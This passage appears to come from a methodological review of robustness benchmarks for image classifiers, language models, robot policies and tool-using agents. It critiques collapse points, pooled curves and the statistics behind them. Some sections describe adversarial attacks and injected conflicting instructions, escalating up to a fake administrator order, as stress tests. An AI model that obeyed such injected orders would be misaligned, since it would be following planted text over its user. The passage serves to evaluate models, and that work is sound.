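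The whole-curve comparison is somewhat biased towards the ensemble. AutoAttack tests one size at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten sizes and joined the results with straight lines, which overstates accuracy wherever the real curve dips below those lines. AutoAttack also used fewer queries, at most about 7,000. The ensemble's advantage is clearest for straight-line distance, where even the 4,000-query version was at least as strong over the whole curve on 12 of the 13 models. For one ImageNet model, AutoAttack measured 20.3% accuracy at its usual limit and the largest ensemble measured 15.5%, so the standard test had overstated accuracy under attack by at least 4.8 points.

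The rankings also depended heavily on attack size. When Scionis and colleagues varied the size of AutoAttack's straight-line attacks, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. When the researchers varied the largest single change allowed, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places. Some of this movement may be noise, since each test used 1,000 images and many defences can have similar accuracies at the smallest and largest attack sizes.

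Scionis and colleagues propose a Defense Optimality Index, which divides the area under a model's accuracy curve by the area for a hypothetical best defence. For each image, this defence has the largest breaking point that any tested model achieved. The area is measured up to the point where the best defence's accuracy reaches zero, so nobody has to choose an upper limit. This also means that the index ranks models by their average breaking point and can't show whether accuracy drops abruptly. They acknowledge that an area doesn't show whether a defence is stronger against small changes or large ones. The ranking also depends on how distance is measured. The CIFAR-10 defence that ranked first when distance was the largest single change ranked 16th of 20 when it was straight-line distance.

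More queries can only lower a measured curve. Scionis and colleagues would therefore reject a new defence without further testing if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it doesn't prove that the new defence is worse, because a stronger attack might lower the established defence's curve even further. All the attacks in the ensemble also rely on gradients, so a defence that merely hides its gradients could look much more robust than it is.

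### Counting steps instead of size

Durgule also counted the steps each attack took to first change the label, using 3,000 images that each network had classified correctly. The attack had 20 steps and a fixed size limit of 0.1. The ordinarily trained network usually failed after the first step. The network trained on attacks of size 0.1 failed at scattered steps, while the network trained on attacks of size 0.2 kept the correct label for many images through all 20 steps.

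The horizontal axis of a plot of survival against steps measures the attacker's effort, rather than the amount of damage as in a robustness curve. The attack starts from a random point within the limit, and each step can change a pixel value by up to 0.025. Many pixels can reach the limit within a few steps, after which further steps mostly rearrange the change without making it larger. An image that fails at step 15 may therefore have changed no more than one that fails at step 5. Halving the step size would probably delay many of the failures without changing the model or its breaking points.

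Durgule concludes that steps to failure separate the three networks more clearly than the other measurements taken during the attack, such as the average growth in error. That may be true, but the counts at size 0.1 can't show the most important difference between the two attack-trained networks. In the full robustness test, both networks kept most of their correct answers at that size (about 85% and 89%), but when the size limit was doubled to 0.2, one fell to 8.4% while the other still scored 68.2%.

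## Experiments with language models

Testers can measure the size of an attack on an image in an exact unit, but they have no common unit for damage to text. They can count mistyped letters, irrelevant sentences or added pages, but they can't convert one count into another.

The same percentage of damage can have different effects depending on which units of text the tester counts. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, damaged text in six ways and measured how much the output of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing 5% of characters at random changed the output by 0.54, while replacing 5% of tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes) changed it by 0.18.

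Much of that difference probably comes from the unit of replacement. Replacing 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words, since the chance that all five letters survive is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Replacing 30% of tokens changed the output by 0.58, close to the result for 5% of characters. The choice of unit also matters when measuring length. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, a 2026 study of long documents, measures document length in characters because different models split the same text into different tokens.

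A strong edit can also change the right answer. Splitting the phrase "greater than", for example, can change the logic of a question. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 2,400 questions altered with typing errors, deleted words, and split or merged words. The model flagged only five as having lost information needed for the answer. This suggests the risk is low at the edit strengths tested, but it grows as the edits get heavier.

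### One hundred arithmetic problems at five levels

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested seven types of change to school arithmetic problems, each at five levels. A language model wrote 5,673 altered versions of 100 problems. Automatic checks, mostly for whether the numbers and meaning had been preserved, rejected 1,200 of them, leaving 4,473. Four models answered all the remaining versions: o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash, gpt-4o-mini and phi4-mini, a small model that runs on a local computer.

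Six of the types leave the right answer unchanged: paraphrase, typing errors and similar noise, new formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background text, and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should say that it can't solve it.

A language model asked for a level-3 paraphrase may produce a milder one. Golsefid therefore distinguishes requested severity from measured severity, and a version requested at level 3 but measured at level 2 counts as level 2. For five of the types, the measure is the share of the text that changed:

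magnitude = 1 − 2M / T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the original and altered texts. Each type has its own ranges of magnitude for the five levels, so level 3 of paraphrase isn't equivalent to level 3 of noise.

This measure is easy to reproduce, but it captures only the amount of change, not its difficulty. Doubling a problem's length while keeping the original text intact gives a magnitude of 0.33, whether the new text is harmless or very misleading. Conflicting instructions have a separate five-step scale, running from a mild suggestion ("perhaps") to a fake order from an administrator.

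Golsefid also calculates a score called Stability, which gives more weight to heavily altered problems:

Stability = Σ (correctness × magnitude) / Σ magnitude.

If a model gets a problem with magnitude 0.1 right and one with magnitude 0.4 wrong, its accuracy is 50% but its Stability is 20%. Rearranging the formula gives

Stability = accuracy + covariance(correctness, magnitude) / average magnitude.

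The gap between Stability and accuracy therefore shows whether failures tend to occur on the more heavily altered problems, but not whether they build up gradually or start abruptly, because Stability is a weighted average. The weights also make little sense for conflicting instructions, because a long, polite suggestion changes more characters than a short command to ignore the question and so counts for more.

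Golsefid sets the collapse point at 80% of clean accuracy. In the table, a dash means that the model never fell that far.

| | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 98 | 94 | 89 | 72 |
| Collapse threshold (%) | 78 | 75 | 71 | 58 |
| Accuracy at level 5, all types pooled (%) | 65 | 46 | 41 | 41 |
| **Collapse point (level)** | | | | |
| Paraphrase | – | – | – | – |
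| Noise | – | – | – | 2 |
| Formatting | – | – | – | – |
| Irrelevant sentences | – | – | 1 | – |
| Extra background text | – | – | 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable problems | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The threshold is about 71% for gpt-4o-mini and about 58% for phi4-mini, so an accuracy of 65% would count as a collapse for gpt-4o-mini but not for phi4-mini. Like a relative drop, the threshold measures how much of its own ability each model keeps, so someone choosing between the two models also needs their accuracies.

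Reporting the collapse points as whole numbers also overstates their certainty. Each type has about 80 to 160 tests per level on average, all derived from the same 100 problems. Near the threshold, the standard error is roughly 4 points, so chance could easily move a collapse point by a level.

### Where the pooled cliff comes from

When Golsefid pools all seven types, accuracy declines gradually up to level 4 and then drops sharply at level 5. Gemini-2.5-flash, for example, falls from 94% on the original problems to 46% at level 5. Golsefid attributes the drop to unanswerable problems with impossible premises, all of which are at level 5.

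As Golsefid acknowledges, however, the five levels of unanswerable problems are five different kinds. Impossible premises, for example, are not a stronger form of anything at level 4.

| Level | Why the problem is unanswerable | Correctly refused or flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential information is missing | 92–95 |
| 2 | The evidence is fabricated | 78–90 |
| 3 | Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74 |
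| 4 | Something in the problem doesn't exist | 33–67 |
| 5 | The premise is impossible | 7–8 for three models, 47 for phi4-mini |

If Golsefid had numbered impossible premises as level 1, their part of the drop would have come at level 1. The collapse points for this type also depend on the numbering. They compare scores for declining to solve arithmetic problems with a threshold based on solving them, which is a different skill.

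The results for separate types differ greatly from the pooled curve. Both o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash stay above their thresholds through level 5 on five of the six types that preserve the answer, and phi4-mini does so on four. Gemini-2.5-flash's five types are paraphrase, noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences and extra text. On these, it loses at most 19 points from its clean accuracy at level 5, whereas the pooled curve shows a loss of 48, so the pooled curve overstates the loss on each type by at least 29 points.

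The mix of problems must also change between levels. Gemini-2.5-flash gets at least 75% right on each of those five types at level 5, but its pooled accuracy there is only 46%, so those types can make up at most about 62% of the level-5 tests. The other 38% or more must be conflicting instructions and unanswerable problems, which are only 22% of the whole set. A pooled curve can fall only because the later levels contain more of the types that models find hard.

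But impossible premises can't explain the whole cliff. Gemini-2.5-flash and o4-mini do equally badly on them, and both do well on the five types above. Yet o4-mini's pooled accuracy at level 5 is 19 points higher. Most of that gap must come from conflicting instructions, on which both models collapse at level 5.

Those failures are real, and all four models have them. The problem and its numbers are still there, and the model gets the answer wrong because of an added sentence. It's debatable whether a model should disregard an order in the user's own message, but gpt-4o-mini collapses at level 2, where the added text only hints at the wrong operation. Its collapses with irrelevant sentences and extra text are also real, and they come well before level 5.

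The paper gives the number of tests for each type but not for each type at each level, so readers can't calculate from it exactly how much each cause contributed. Golsefid has published the tests, which would make the calculation easy. It would be simpler to leave unanswerable problems out of the pooled curve and report each kind separately.

### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, inserted more and more irrelevant sentences, with or without numbers, into arithmetic problems. They added one, two and three sentences, then as many as the problem already had (N), then twice as many (2N). These are some of the accuracies (%) with sentences that contain numbers.

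| Sentences added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | N | 2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 84.5 | 83.4 | 78.2 | 77.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 81.3 | 71.3 | 67.8 | 63.8 | 55.9 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.0 | 61.6 | 58.2 | 55.0 | 52.3 | 48.3 |

Measured per sentence, Gemma-2-9b is most sensitive to the first distraction, which lowers its performance by 10 points. The 24-point drop in the last step looks like a collapse, but in a four-sentence problem that step adds four sentences, so the drop is about 6 points per sentence. The levels can also be out of order, because in a two-sentence problem level N adds fewer sentences than the level before it.

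Sun and colleagues report a maximum drop of 51.55%, measured in percentage points. This was for Gemma-2-2b, whose accuracy fell from 63.5% to 12.0%, a relative drop of 81%. The model's accuracy was higher, at 20%, when the testers deleted the question and left only the facts.

Sentences without numbers did much less harm. GPT-4o lost only about 1 point at the highest level, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 4. Sun and colleagues conclude that models are extremely sensitive to numerical information, but the sentences with numbers also look as if they belong, because they came from other arithmetic problems. Those without numbers came from a list of 20 general facts. Using general facts that contain numbers, such as the height of a mountain, would better test whether the numbers themselves cause the harm.

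Some of the inserted sentences may also have changed the right answer. For example, "He gives half of them to his sister" could be irrelevant to one problem but change the answer to another. Sun and colleagues describe inspecting only the sentences without numbers, and each added sentence increases the chance of including one that changes the answer. Part of the decline could therefore come from marking correct answers as wrong.

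### Simulated patients

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) varied a patient's behaviour in steps, rather than the wording of a question. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played doctors questioning a patient played by another language model, across 85 medical cases. The patient could be difficult in five ways, each with a moderate and an extreme level. The table gives the five models' average accuracy (%) for three of these behaviours.

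| | Cooperative | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding or denying the illness | 78.8 | 73.0 | 68.5 |
| Contradicting themselves, then fabricating symptoms | 78.8 | 75.8 | 56.5 |
| Reluctance, then withholding information | 78.8 | 76.0 | 68.9 |

Luo and colleagues describe the first row as a smooth decline and the second as a threshold effect, since 19 of the 22 points disappear in the second step. The size of that drop is convincing. Fabrication was the only behaviour that significantly lowered every model's accuracy on its own.

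Its abruptness is harder to judge. With only two steps, one always accounts for at least half of the loss, so even the smooth decline in the first row would technically contain a cliff. The two levels may also involve different behaviours. A patient who contradicts themselves about a real symptom makes the doctor's job harder, but an invented symptom can point to a different disease. One patient with a dangerous reaction to medication invented a headache and a sore neck, and most of the models diagnosed meningitis.

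The researchers also measured the share of relevant facts revealed in each conversation, but it didn't predict the loss of accuracy. Fabrication reduced the share of facts revealed by 6 percentage points and accuracy by 22, while withholding information reduced them by about 8 and 10 points. False information did more damage than missing information, so a scale based on missing facts would rank these behaviours in the wrong order.

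Combining two patient behaviours could lower accuracy much more than either did alone. For a patient with a common form of vertigo, all five models reached the right diagnosis when the patient only gave false details or only withheld information. When the patient did both, four of the five diagnosed a minor stroke. Across all the cases, accuracy for pairs that included fabrication was 19% to 30% lower than multiplying the separate effects would predict. For the other three pairs, accuracy was close to the prediction.

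### Context length

Input length, at least, is a quantity that a tester can double. Many tests hide one fact in a long document and ask about it. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) made this harder by avoiding shared words between the fact and the question. For example, a document might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

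They call a text length effective if the model still reaches at least 85% of its base score, which comes from texts of up to 1,000 tokens. The table shows four of their 13 models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Command R+ | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | 99.3 | 97.3 | 90.9 | 76.7 |
| 85% threshold | 84.4 | 82.7 | 77.3 | 65.2 |
| Score at 1,000 tokens | 98.1 | 94.2 | 77.0 | 65.7 |
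| 2,000 tokens | 98.0 | 87.4 | 73.5 | 54.4 |
| 4,000 tokens | 95.7 | 81.5 | 66.2 | 44.1 |
| 8,000 tokens | 89.2 | 72.1 | 39.5 | 31.9 |
| 16,000 tokens | 81.6 | 59.5 | 21.3 | 22.6 |
| 32,000 tokens | 69.7 | 42.7 | 7.4 | 14.2 |
| Effective length (tokens) | 8,000 | 2,000 | under 1,000 | 1,000 |

All four models had an advertised limit of 128,000 tokens, so the effective length is a useful correction to that figure. But it is a collapse point and has the same weaknesses. At 1,000 tokens, Command R+ misses its threshold by 0.3 points and Llama 3.1 8B passes its own by 0.5. Llama therefore has the longer effective length, even though it scored 11 points lower on the same texts. Each score rests on 7,540 tests, but these use only 58 pairs of questions and facts, so margins of 0.3 and 0.5 points could be due to chance.

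The base score also makes the threshold harder to reach. For each question, Modarressi and colleagues take the model's best result at 250, 500 or 1,000 tokens, then average these across questions. The best of three noisy results is usually higher than the model's typical performance, so part of the first drop may result only from how they calculate the base score.

None of the four models declines abruptly. GPT-4o's decline speeds up when measured per doubling of tokens, and its largest drop, 12 points, comes between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. But each doubling adds more tokens than the last. Measured per thousand tokens, the decline is fastest between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and slows after that.

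An earlier test, RULER, used a fixed standard instead. *AI-native Memory* (2024) explains that RULER counted a length as effective if the model still outperformed Llama-2-7B, an older model with a 4,000-token limit. By this standard, GPT-4's effective length was 64,000 tokens, half of the advertised 128,000. A fixed standard favors models that score high at every length, while NoLiMa's relative standard favors models that keep their starting score, whatever it was.

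The choice between absolute and relative drop also matters for judging improvements. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tests a way of adjusting how a model encodes the positions of words. On NoLiMa, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The model is more accurate at both lengths, but it looks less robust by absolute drop because it now loses 27 points over that range instead of 20. It looks more robust by relative drop because it keeps 52% of its 4,000-token accuracy instead of 47%.

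Newer models can handle much longer texts. GraphWalks tests how well a model follows connections through a large network. Agentpedia, citing an Anthropic system card from June 2026, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on this test at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 kept 87% of its 256,000-token score and Opus 4.8 kept 79%, so only Mythos 5 would pass a rule that requires models to keep 85%.

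Scores at only two lengths can't show whether either model declined gradually. They are also a poor guide to performance on other tasks, since Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on a different GraphWalks task with a million tokens. Length is easier to measure than most damage to text, but the difficulty of a million-token input depends on the task.

### Tests at a single strength

Most language-model tests apply each perturbation at one strength. The main results in *Brittlebench* use a fixed setting for each one, such as typing errors in about half the words or five extra characters at each end of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues sorted the perturbations into four groups. For each group, they took the largest loss any of its perturbations caused and averaged it over six multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the losses, in points, for four of the eight models.

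| | Changes to words | Extra characters at the ends | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Averaging across each row would hide the most useful information. Changes to words lower every model's score. Extra quotation marks or blank lines hardly affect GPT-5 but lower Llama 3.1 8B's score by over 20 points. An engineer using the Llama model could prevent much of this drop by removing stray characters from the input.

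A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the effect because it counts a swap between two nearly equal models the same as a complete reversal, so the rank correlations are more informative. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.94. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, equivalent to about two such swaps. Adding quotation marks or blank lines at the ends changed the ranking much more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

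These results are good evidence of which changes matter, but they can't show whether a model degrades gradually. A test at one strength gives two measurements, the accuracy before and after the change, and any curve could connect them. Llama 3.1 8B's 21.6-point drop might come mostly from the first extra character, or build up by a few points with each one. Testing more types of perturbation doesn't help, because each type has its own curve and still gets only two measurements.

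In a smaller experiment with two large open models, Romanou and colleagues varied the strength of the perturbations. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typing errors. Extra spaces and blank lines made little difference, while larger numbers of quotation marks caused sharper drops. These differences in shape don't appear in the main results. The smaller experiment averages accuracy over benchmarks, though, so a steady average decline could still hide sharp drops on individual benchmarks.

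They also calculate a brittleness score, which is the share of the variation in right and wrong answers that comes from changes in wording. If pᵢ is the share of versions of question i that a model gets right, and p̄ is its overall accuracy, the score on one benchmark is

brittleness = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

A model with 60% accuracy scores 0 if it gets the same questions right in every version, and 1 if it gets each question right in six versions out of ten. The score was about 0.5 for most of the open models and over 0.25 for the commercial ones. However, like the coefficient of variation, the score doesn't account for the order of the severity levels.

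The opposite problem is a curve with several levels of damage but no undamaged baseline. In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) altered customers' shopping histories at five levels and measured how much a model's explanations of its product recommendations changed. Average similarity to the original explanation was 0.533 at level 1, fell to a low of 0.517 at level 4, and was 0.524 at level 5. They call this graceful degradation.

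Almost all of the change had happened by level 1. An explanation has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the score fell by 0.47 from the undamaged baseline to level 1 and by 0.01 afterwards. That could be an abrupt early drop followed by a plateau. It could also have little to do with the damage, because a language model often words the same explanation differently each time. Generating two explanations from the same unaltered history would show how much similarity to expect without damage. If that similarity is about 0.53, the test has found almost no effect at any level.

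### Whether robustness follows from accuracy

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, whose study of nine models was discussed earlier, argue that robustness should improve by itself as models master a task. This is close to the claim that accurate models are always robust, which would make most of these tests unnecessary if it were true.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a close relationship between accuracy and robustness, but part of it is built into their measure, which counts a question as robust only if the model gives the same answer in all 24 variations. If mistakes were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would be right all 24 times on 48% of questions, and a model with 80% accuracy would be right all 24 times on 0.5%. The researchers compared their results with this kind of chance baseline. On film reviews, where accuracy was 95% to 97%, models were consistent on 81% to 94% of questions,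 compared with 33% to 54% expected by chance. Models are therefore much more consistent than they would be if their mistakes were independent, but the measure must still approach 100% as accuracy does.

Their datasets also range from judging whether a film review is positive to answering graduate-level science questions. A strong correlation across such a range mostly shows that models answer easy questions consistently, and is weaker evidence of which of two models is more robust on the same task. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, two of their models differed by 6 points in accuracy but by about 40 in consistency.

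The tests with heavier damage give better reasons for doubt. In Sun and colleagues' results, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Math-7B start within about 2 points of each other, but under the heaviest distraction GPT-4o loses 4 points and the Qwen model loses 27. Gemma-2-9b starts 11 points above Llama-3-8B and ends 16 below it. With a single irrelevant sentence added, Gemma-2-9b is still well ahead, so a mild test would not have shown the reversal.

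Golsefid found a similar reversal. Gpt-4o-mini is 17 points more accurate than phi4-mini on the original problems, but its Stability is lower when extra background text is added (65% versus 78%). Reasoning doesn't reliably help either. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its accuracy improved, but its average loss from changes to words shrank only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

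Luo and colleagues go further and conclude that resistance to false information is largely unrelated to diagnostic ability. Their main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest accuracy with cooperative patients (90.6%) and the largest worst-case drop (54.1 points). But it also had the most accuracy to lose, and its relative drop of 60% was slightly smaller than the 62% for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Five models are too few to show that the two abilities are unrelated.

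Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to how a model will handle small changes in wording on a task it has nearly mastered. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested only small wording changes, and their advice to put less effort into measuring robustness makes most sense for such changes on nearly mastered tasks. The advice doesn't extend to long distractions, conflicting instructions or false information, because models with similar accuracy on unmodified prompts can fail at very different strengths of these disturbances.

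## Trials of simulated robots and software agents

A robot's mistake can change what it sees next, whereas a language model that gets one exam question wrong still sees the same next question. For example, a robot that misjudges where a cup is may knock it over, and its next camera image then shows a scene unlike anything in its training. Errors can grow this way, but the robot may also get a chance to recover, such as by trying again after missing the cup. Most tests record only whether the robot finished the task, so a slightly worse grip can leave the score unchanged or turn a success into a failure, as with all-or-nothing scoring of long answers.

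In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much the chance to correct errors matters. They tested vision-language-action models, the kind of robot-control model in the LIBERO-Plus experiments, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, normally makes 20 movements a second and plans eight each time it looks at the scene. At five movements a second, each movement carried the arm too far, and the model finished all eight before looking again. Its success rate fell to 10% of normal. Allowing four times as long raised this to only 21%, but letting the model look as often as before raised it to 80%.

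### Loss on first exposure and later decline

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven models on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 22 types of perturbation at three severity levels. The perturbations affect the camera images, the instruction, the robot's readings of its own position, its movements or the objects around it. Each point on a curve is based on 200 attempts, five per task. The models' success rates ranged from 79% to 97% without perturbation, and their average success rates under perturbation ranged from 40% to 63%.

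Their curves show the share of its clean success rate that each model retained, or one minus the relative drop. Under motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT retained 60.5%, 28.6% and 2.2% at the three levels, while TBD-VLA stayed near 68%. With a distracting instruction, OpenVLA-OFT retained 0.5% at the mildest level. The table shows the success rates (%) behind these curves and splits each loss (in percentage points) into what was lost at first exposure and what was lost later.

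| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Loss by level 1 | Loss from level 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, motion blur | 92.5 | 56.0 | 26.5 | 2.0 | 36.5 | 54.0 |
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | 95.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 30.0 | 1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, distracting instruction | 92.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 0.5 |

TBD-VLA loses 31 points in total, 30 of them in the first step, from no blur to level 1. Its curve looks flat only because it starts at level 1. TBD-VLA therefore has a cliff and OpenVLA-OFT does not, even though TBD-VLA handles heavy blur far better. The blur streaks are 5, 9 and 15 pixels long. OpenVLA-OFT loses about 7 points per pixel up to 9 pixels and 4 per pixel after that, as its success rate approaches zero.

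The mildest distracting instruction keeps the original instruction and adds one clause. AVA-VLA also fails almost completely at this level, while the other five models retain roughly 60% to 73% at every level. Adding a harmless clause instead would show whether the two failing models are affected by the distraction itself or by any extra text.

The losses at level 1 are suspiciously large. JPEG compression at quality 90, which is barely visible, lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 22.5 points and that of another model, GR00T-N1.7, by 33.5 points. Many other mild perturbations lowered scores by 20 to 30 points, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why. By contrast, in LIBERO-RIG, which changes the robot's hardware and setup at five levels, the mildest level lowered average success only from 93.2% to 91.4%.

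Both tests included OpenVLA-OFT, and its results differ greatly for similar perturbations. When Cui and colleagues turned the camera by 5 degrees, the model's success rate was still at least 87%. In LIBERO-MOR, turning the camera by up to 5 degrees and shifting it by up to 1 cm lowered the success rate to 58.5%. Noise of 5 cm in the reported position of the robot's hand barely lowered the success rate in LIBERO-RIG, but noise of 1 cm, with some added rotation, lowered it to 52% in LIBERO-MOR.

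The second difference may have arisen because LIBERO-MOR's noise also reached the controller that moves the arm. Cui and colleagues found that 2 cm of noise in the controller's input cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 47% on one group of tasks. Such noise wouldn't explain the losses under light compression, so the clean and perturbed runs may differ in some other way. Running the perturbation software at zero strength would check this. Until someone does, the decline from level 1 to level 3 is better evidence than the drop from the clean run to level 1, because all three levels went through the same software.

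### How many reversals could be chance

Chen and colleagues flagged every case in which success rose from one level to the next. In five of the models, it rose in 46 of the 220 steps between levels. They caution that small rises may reflect the limited number of episodes or lucky accidents during a task.

With 200 episodes per level and success near 65%, the standard error of a step is about 4.8 points if the levels are independent. It is probably somewhat smaller here, because the tests are paired. Only two of the 46 rises are more than twice their standard error.

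Success changed by five points or less in about half of the 220 steps. If the extra severity had made no real difference in those steps, success would have risen in about 55 of them. It rose in only 37, so chance is enough to explain the small rises.

The exception is adding irrelevant objects to the scene. The success rate of a model called π0.5 rose from 75.5% with one object to 82% with three and 93% with five. The total rise is about five standard errors, and all seven models did better with five objects than with three. Clutter shouldn't make a task easier. The software places objects only where they don't collide with anything, so it may sometimes have run out of room and left some out, which would be easy to check.

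Reversals were also common in LIBERO-RIG, which has 500 episodes per point. Of 304 curves, 82 had at least one reversal, but the few without a downward trend ended at most 1.2 percentage points above where they began. Cui and colleagues resampled whole tasks, as Sawada and Kasahara did, and got a 95% confidence interval of 74.2% to 78.9% for average success at the middle level. This interval is about twelve times as wide as it would be if they treated all 168,000 episodes as independent.

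The order of the levels can also distort a curve. Average success in LIBERO-RIG fell most between levels 3 and 4, from 76.7% to 59.1%. One of its 11 perturbation types varies the number of movements per second, which is 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 at levels 1 to 5. The most harmful rate by far, five, is at level 4 and could account for up to 7 of the 17.6 points lost between levels 3 and 4.

### When success is already zero

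Once a robot fails every task, its success rate can't show what a stronger perturbation does. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) ran into this problem in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* when they attacked the camera images of three models. RD-VLA, which repeatedly refines its plan internally before acting, succeeded 89.2% of the time on clean images. It scored 0% under attacks of size 4/255 and 8/255. The smaller attack could have been just strong enough to cause total failure or far stronger than necessary.

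To find out, they measured how much the robot's movements differed from those in clean runs.

| Attack size | Success (%) | Average difference per movement command | Total drift of the hand (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.0 | 1.51 | 73.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.0 | 1.54 | 74.5 |

Doubling the attack size changed both measures by less than 2%, which is within the margin of error. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the smaller attack was already well past the point of collapse. Locating that point and measuring how abruptly success falls around it would require testing attacks smaller than 4/255.

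However, these measures don't isolate the attack's direct effect on the robot's commands. Soon after an attack begins, the robot sees a different scene from the one in the clean run, so its commands would differ even if the attack stopped. Two complete failures could therefore look equally far from a success. Comparing only the first command avoids this problem because the scene is still the same. Cui and colleagues did this for noise in the reported hand position. At the highest noise level, the first command from the model X-VLA changed by 0.436 and its success rate fell by about 20 points, while OpenVLA-OFT's first command changed by only 0.023 and its success rate hardly fell.

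Trinh and colleagues also added random noise to the movement commands. All three models succeeded at least 76% of the time at a noise level of 0.1 and at most 9% of the time at 0.5. The researchers call this a sharp cliff, but they tested no levels in between. The strongest movement noise in LIBERO-MOR was also 0.1. If the two tests use the same units, LIBERO-MOR's fairly gentle curves for movement noise stop before the range where Trinh and colleagues found the collapse.

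### Software agents at a single strength

Software agents complete tasks by using tools such as file readers and calendars. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which covers work across software applications. They applied each of 12 perturbation types once to every task. Each type removes, adds or falsifies information in the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions.

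The average score fell by 21.8% on APEX-Agents, from 70.3 to 55.0, and by 26.4% on Toolathlon, from 25.0 to 18.4. Toolathlon has the larger relative loss, but its absolute loss is less than half that of APEX-Agents. Averaging the ten models' individual relative losses, instead of comparing average scores, raises Toolathlon's relative loss to 29.9%.

Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the clean APEX-Agents tasks. Under perturbation they scored 54.1 and 36.4, relative losses of 15.5% and 43.1%. However, each clean score comes from one attempt at each of 25 tasks and has a standard error of up to about 10 points, so the tie could easily be due to chance.

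Twenty-five tasks are enough to support the general finding, since all ten models lost performance on both sets, but too few to compare models precisely. On Toolathlon, Qwen3.8-Max completed only three clean tasks, and its relative loss was 40.8%. The loss would have been 11% if it had completed two clean tasks and 56% if it had completed four. The 25 Toolathlon tasks also may not represent the full set of 79, because they are the ones for which Xu and colleagues finished all the runs within their computing budget.

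Like most language-model tests, AgentPerturb uses one strength per perturbation, so it can't show whether success falls gradually or abruptly as a perturbation gets stronger. Sorting the edits by size wouldn't help much, because a larger edit can do less harm. For Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description lowered success by 21.1 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3. A missing tool is easy to notice, but a false description causes no error message. Each edit was tested 19 times, so these drops are net losses of four successes and one success.

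Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, tested seven models at several perturbation strengths. Average success fell from 97.9% on clean tasks to 86.9%, 72.4% and 49.1% under light, medium and heavy perturbation. Each drop is larger than the one before, but the last accounts for just under half of the total. Some of the decline may come from tasks that had become impossible. When perturbations deleted evidence from a tool's output, a person could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 of the light cases checked, but in only 7 of 20 heavy ones. Each task also involves a single tool call, so the curve is weak evidence of how errors build up over a long task.

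### Measuring recovery

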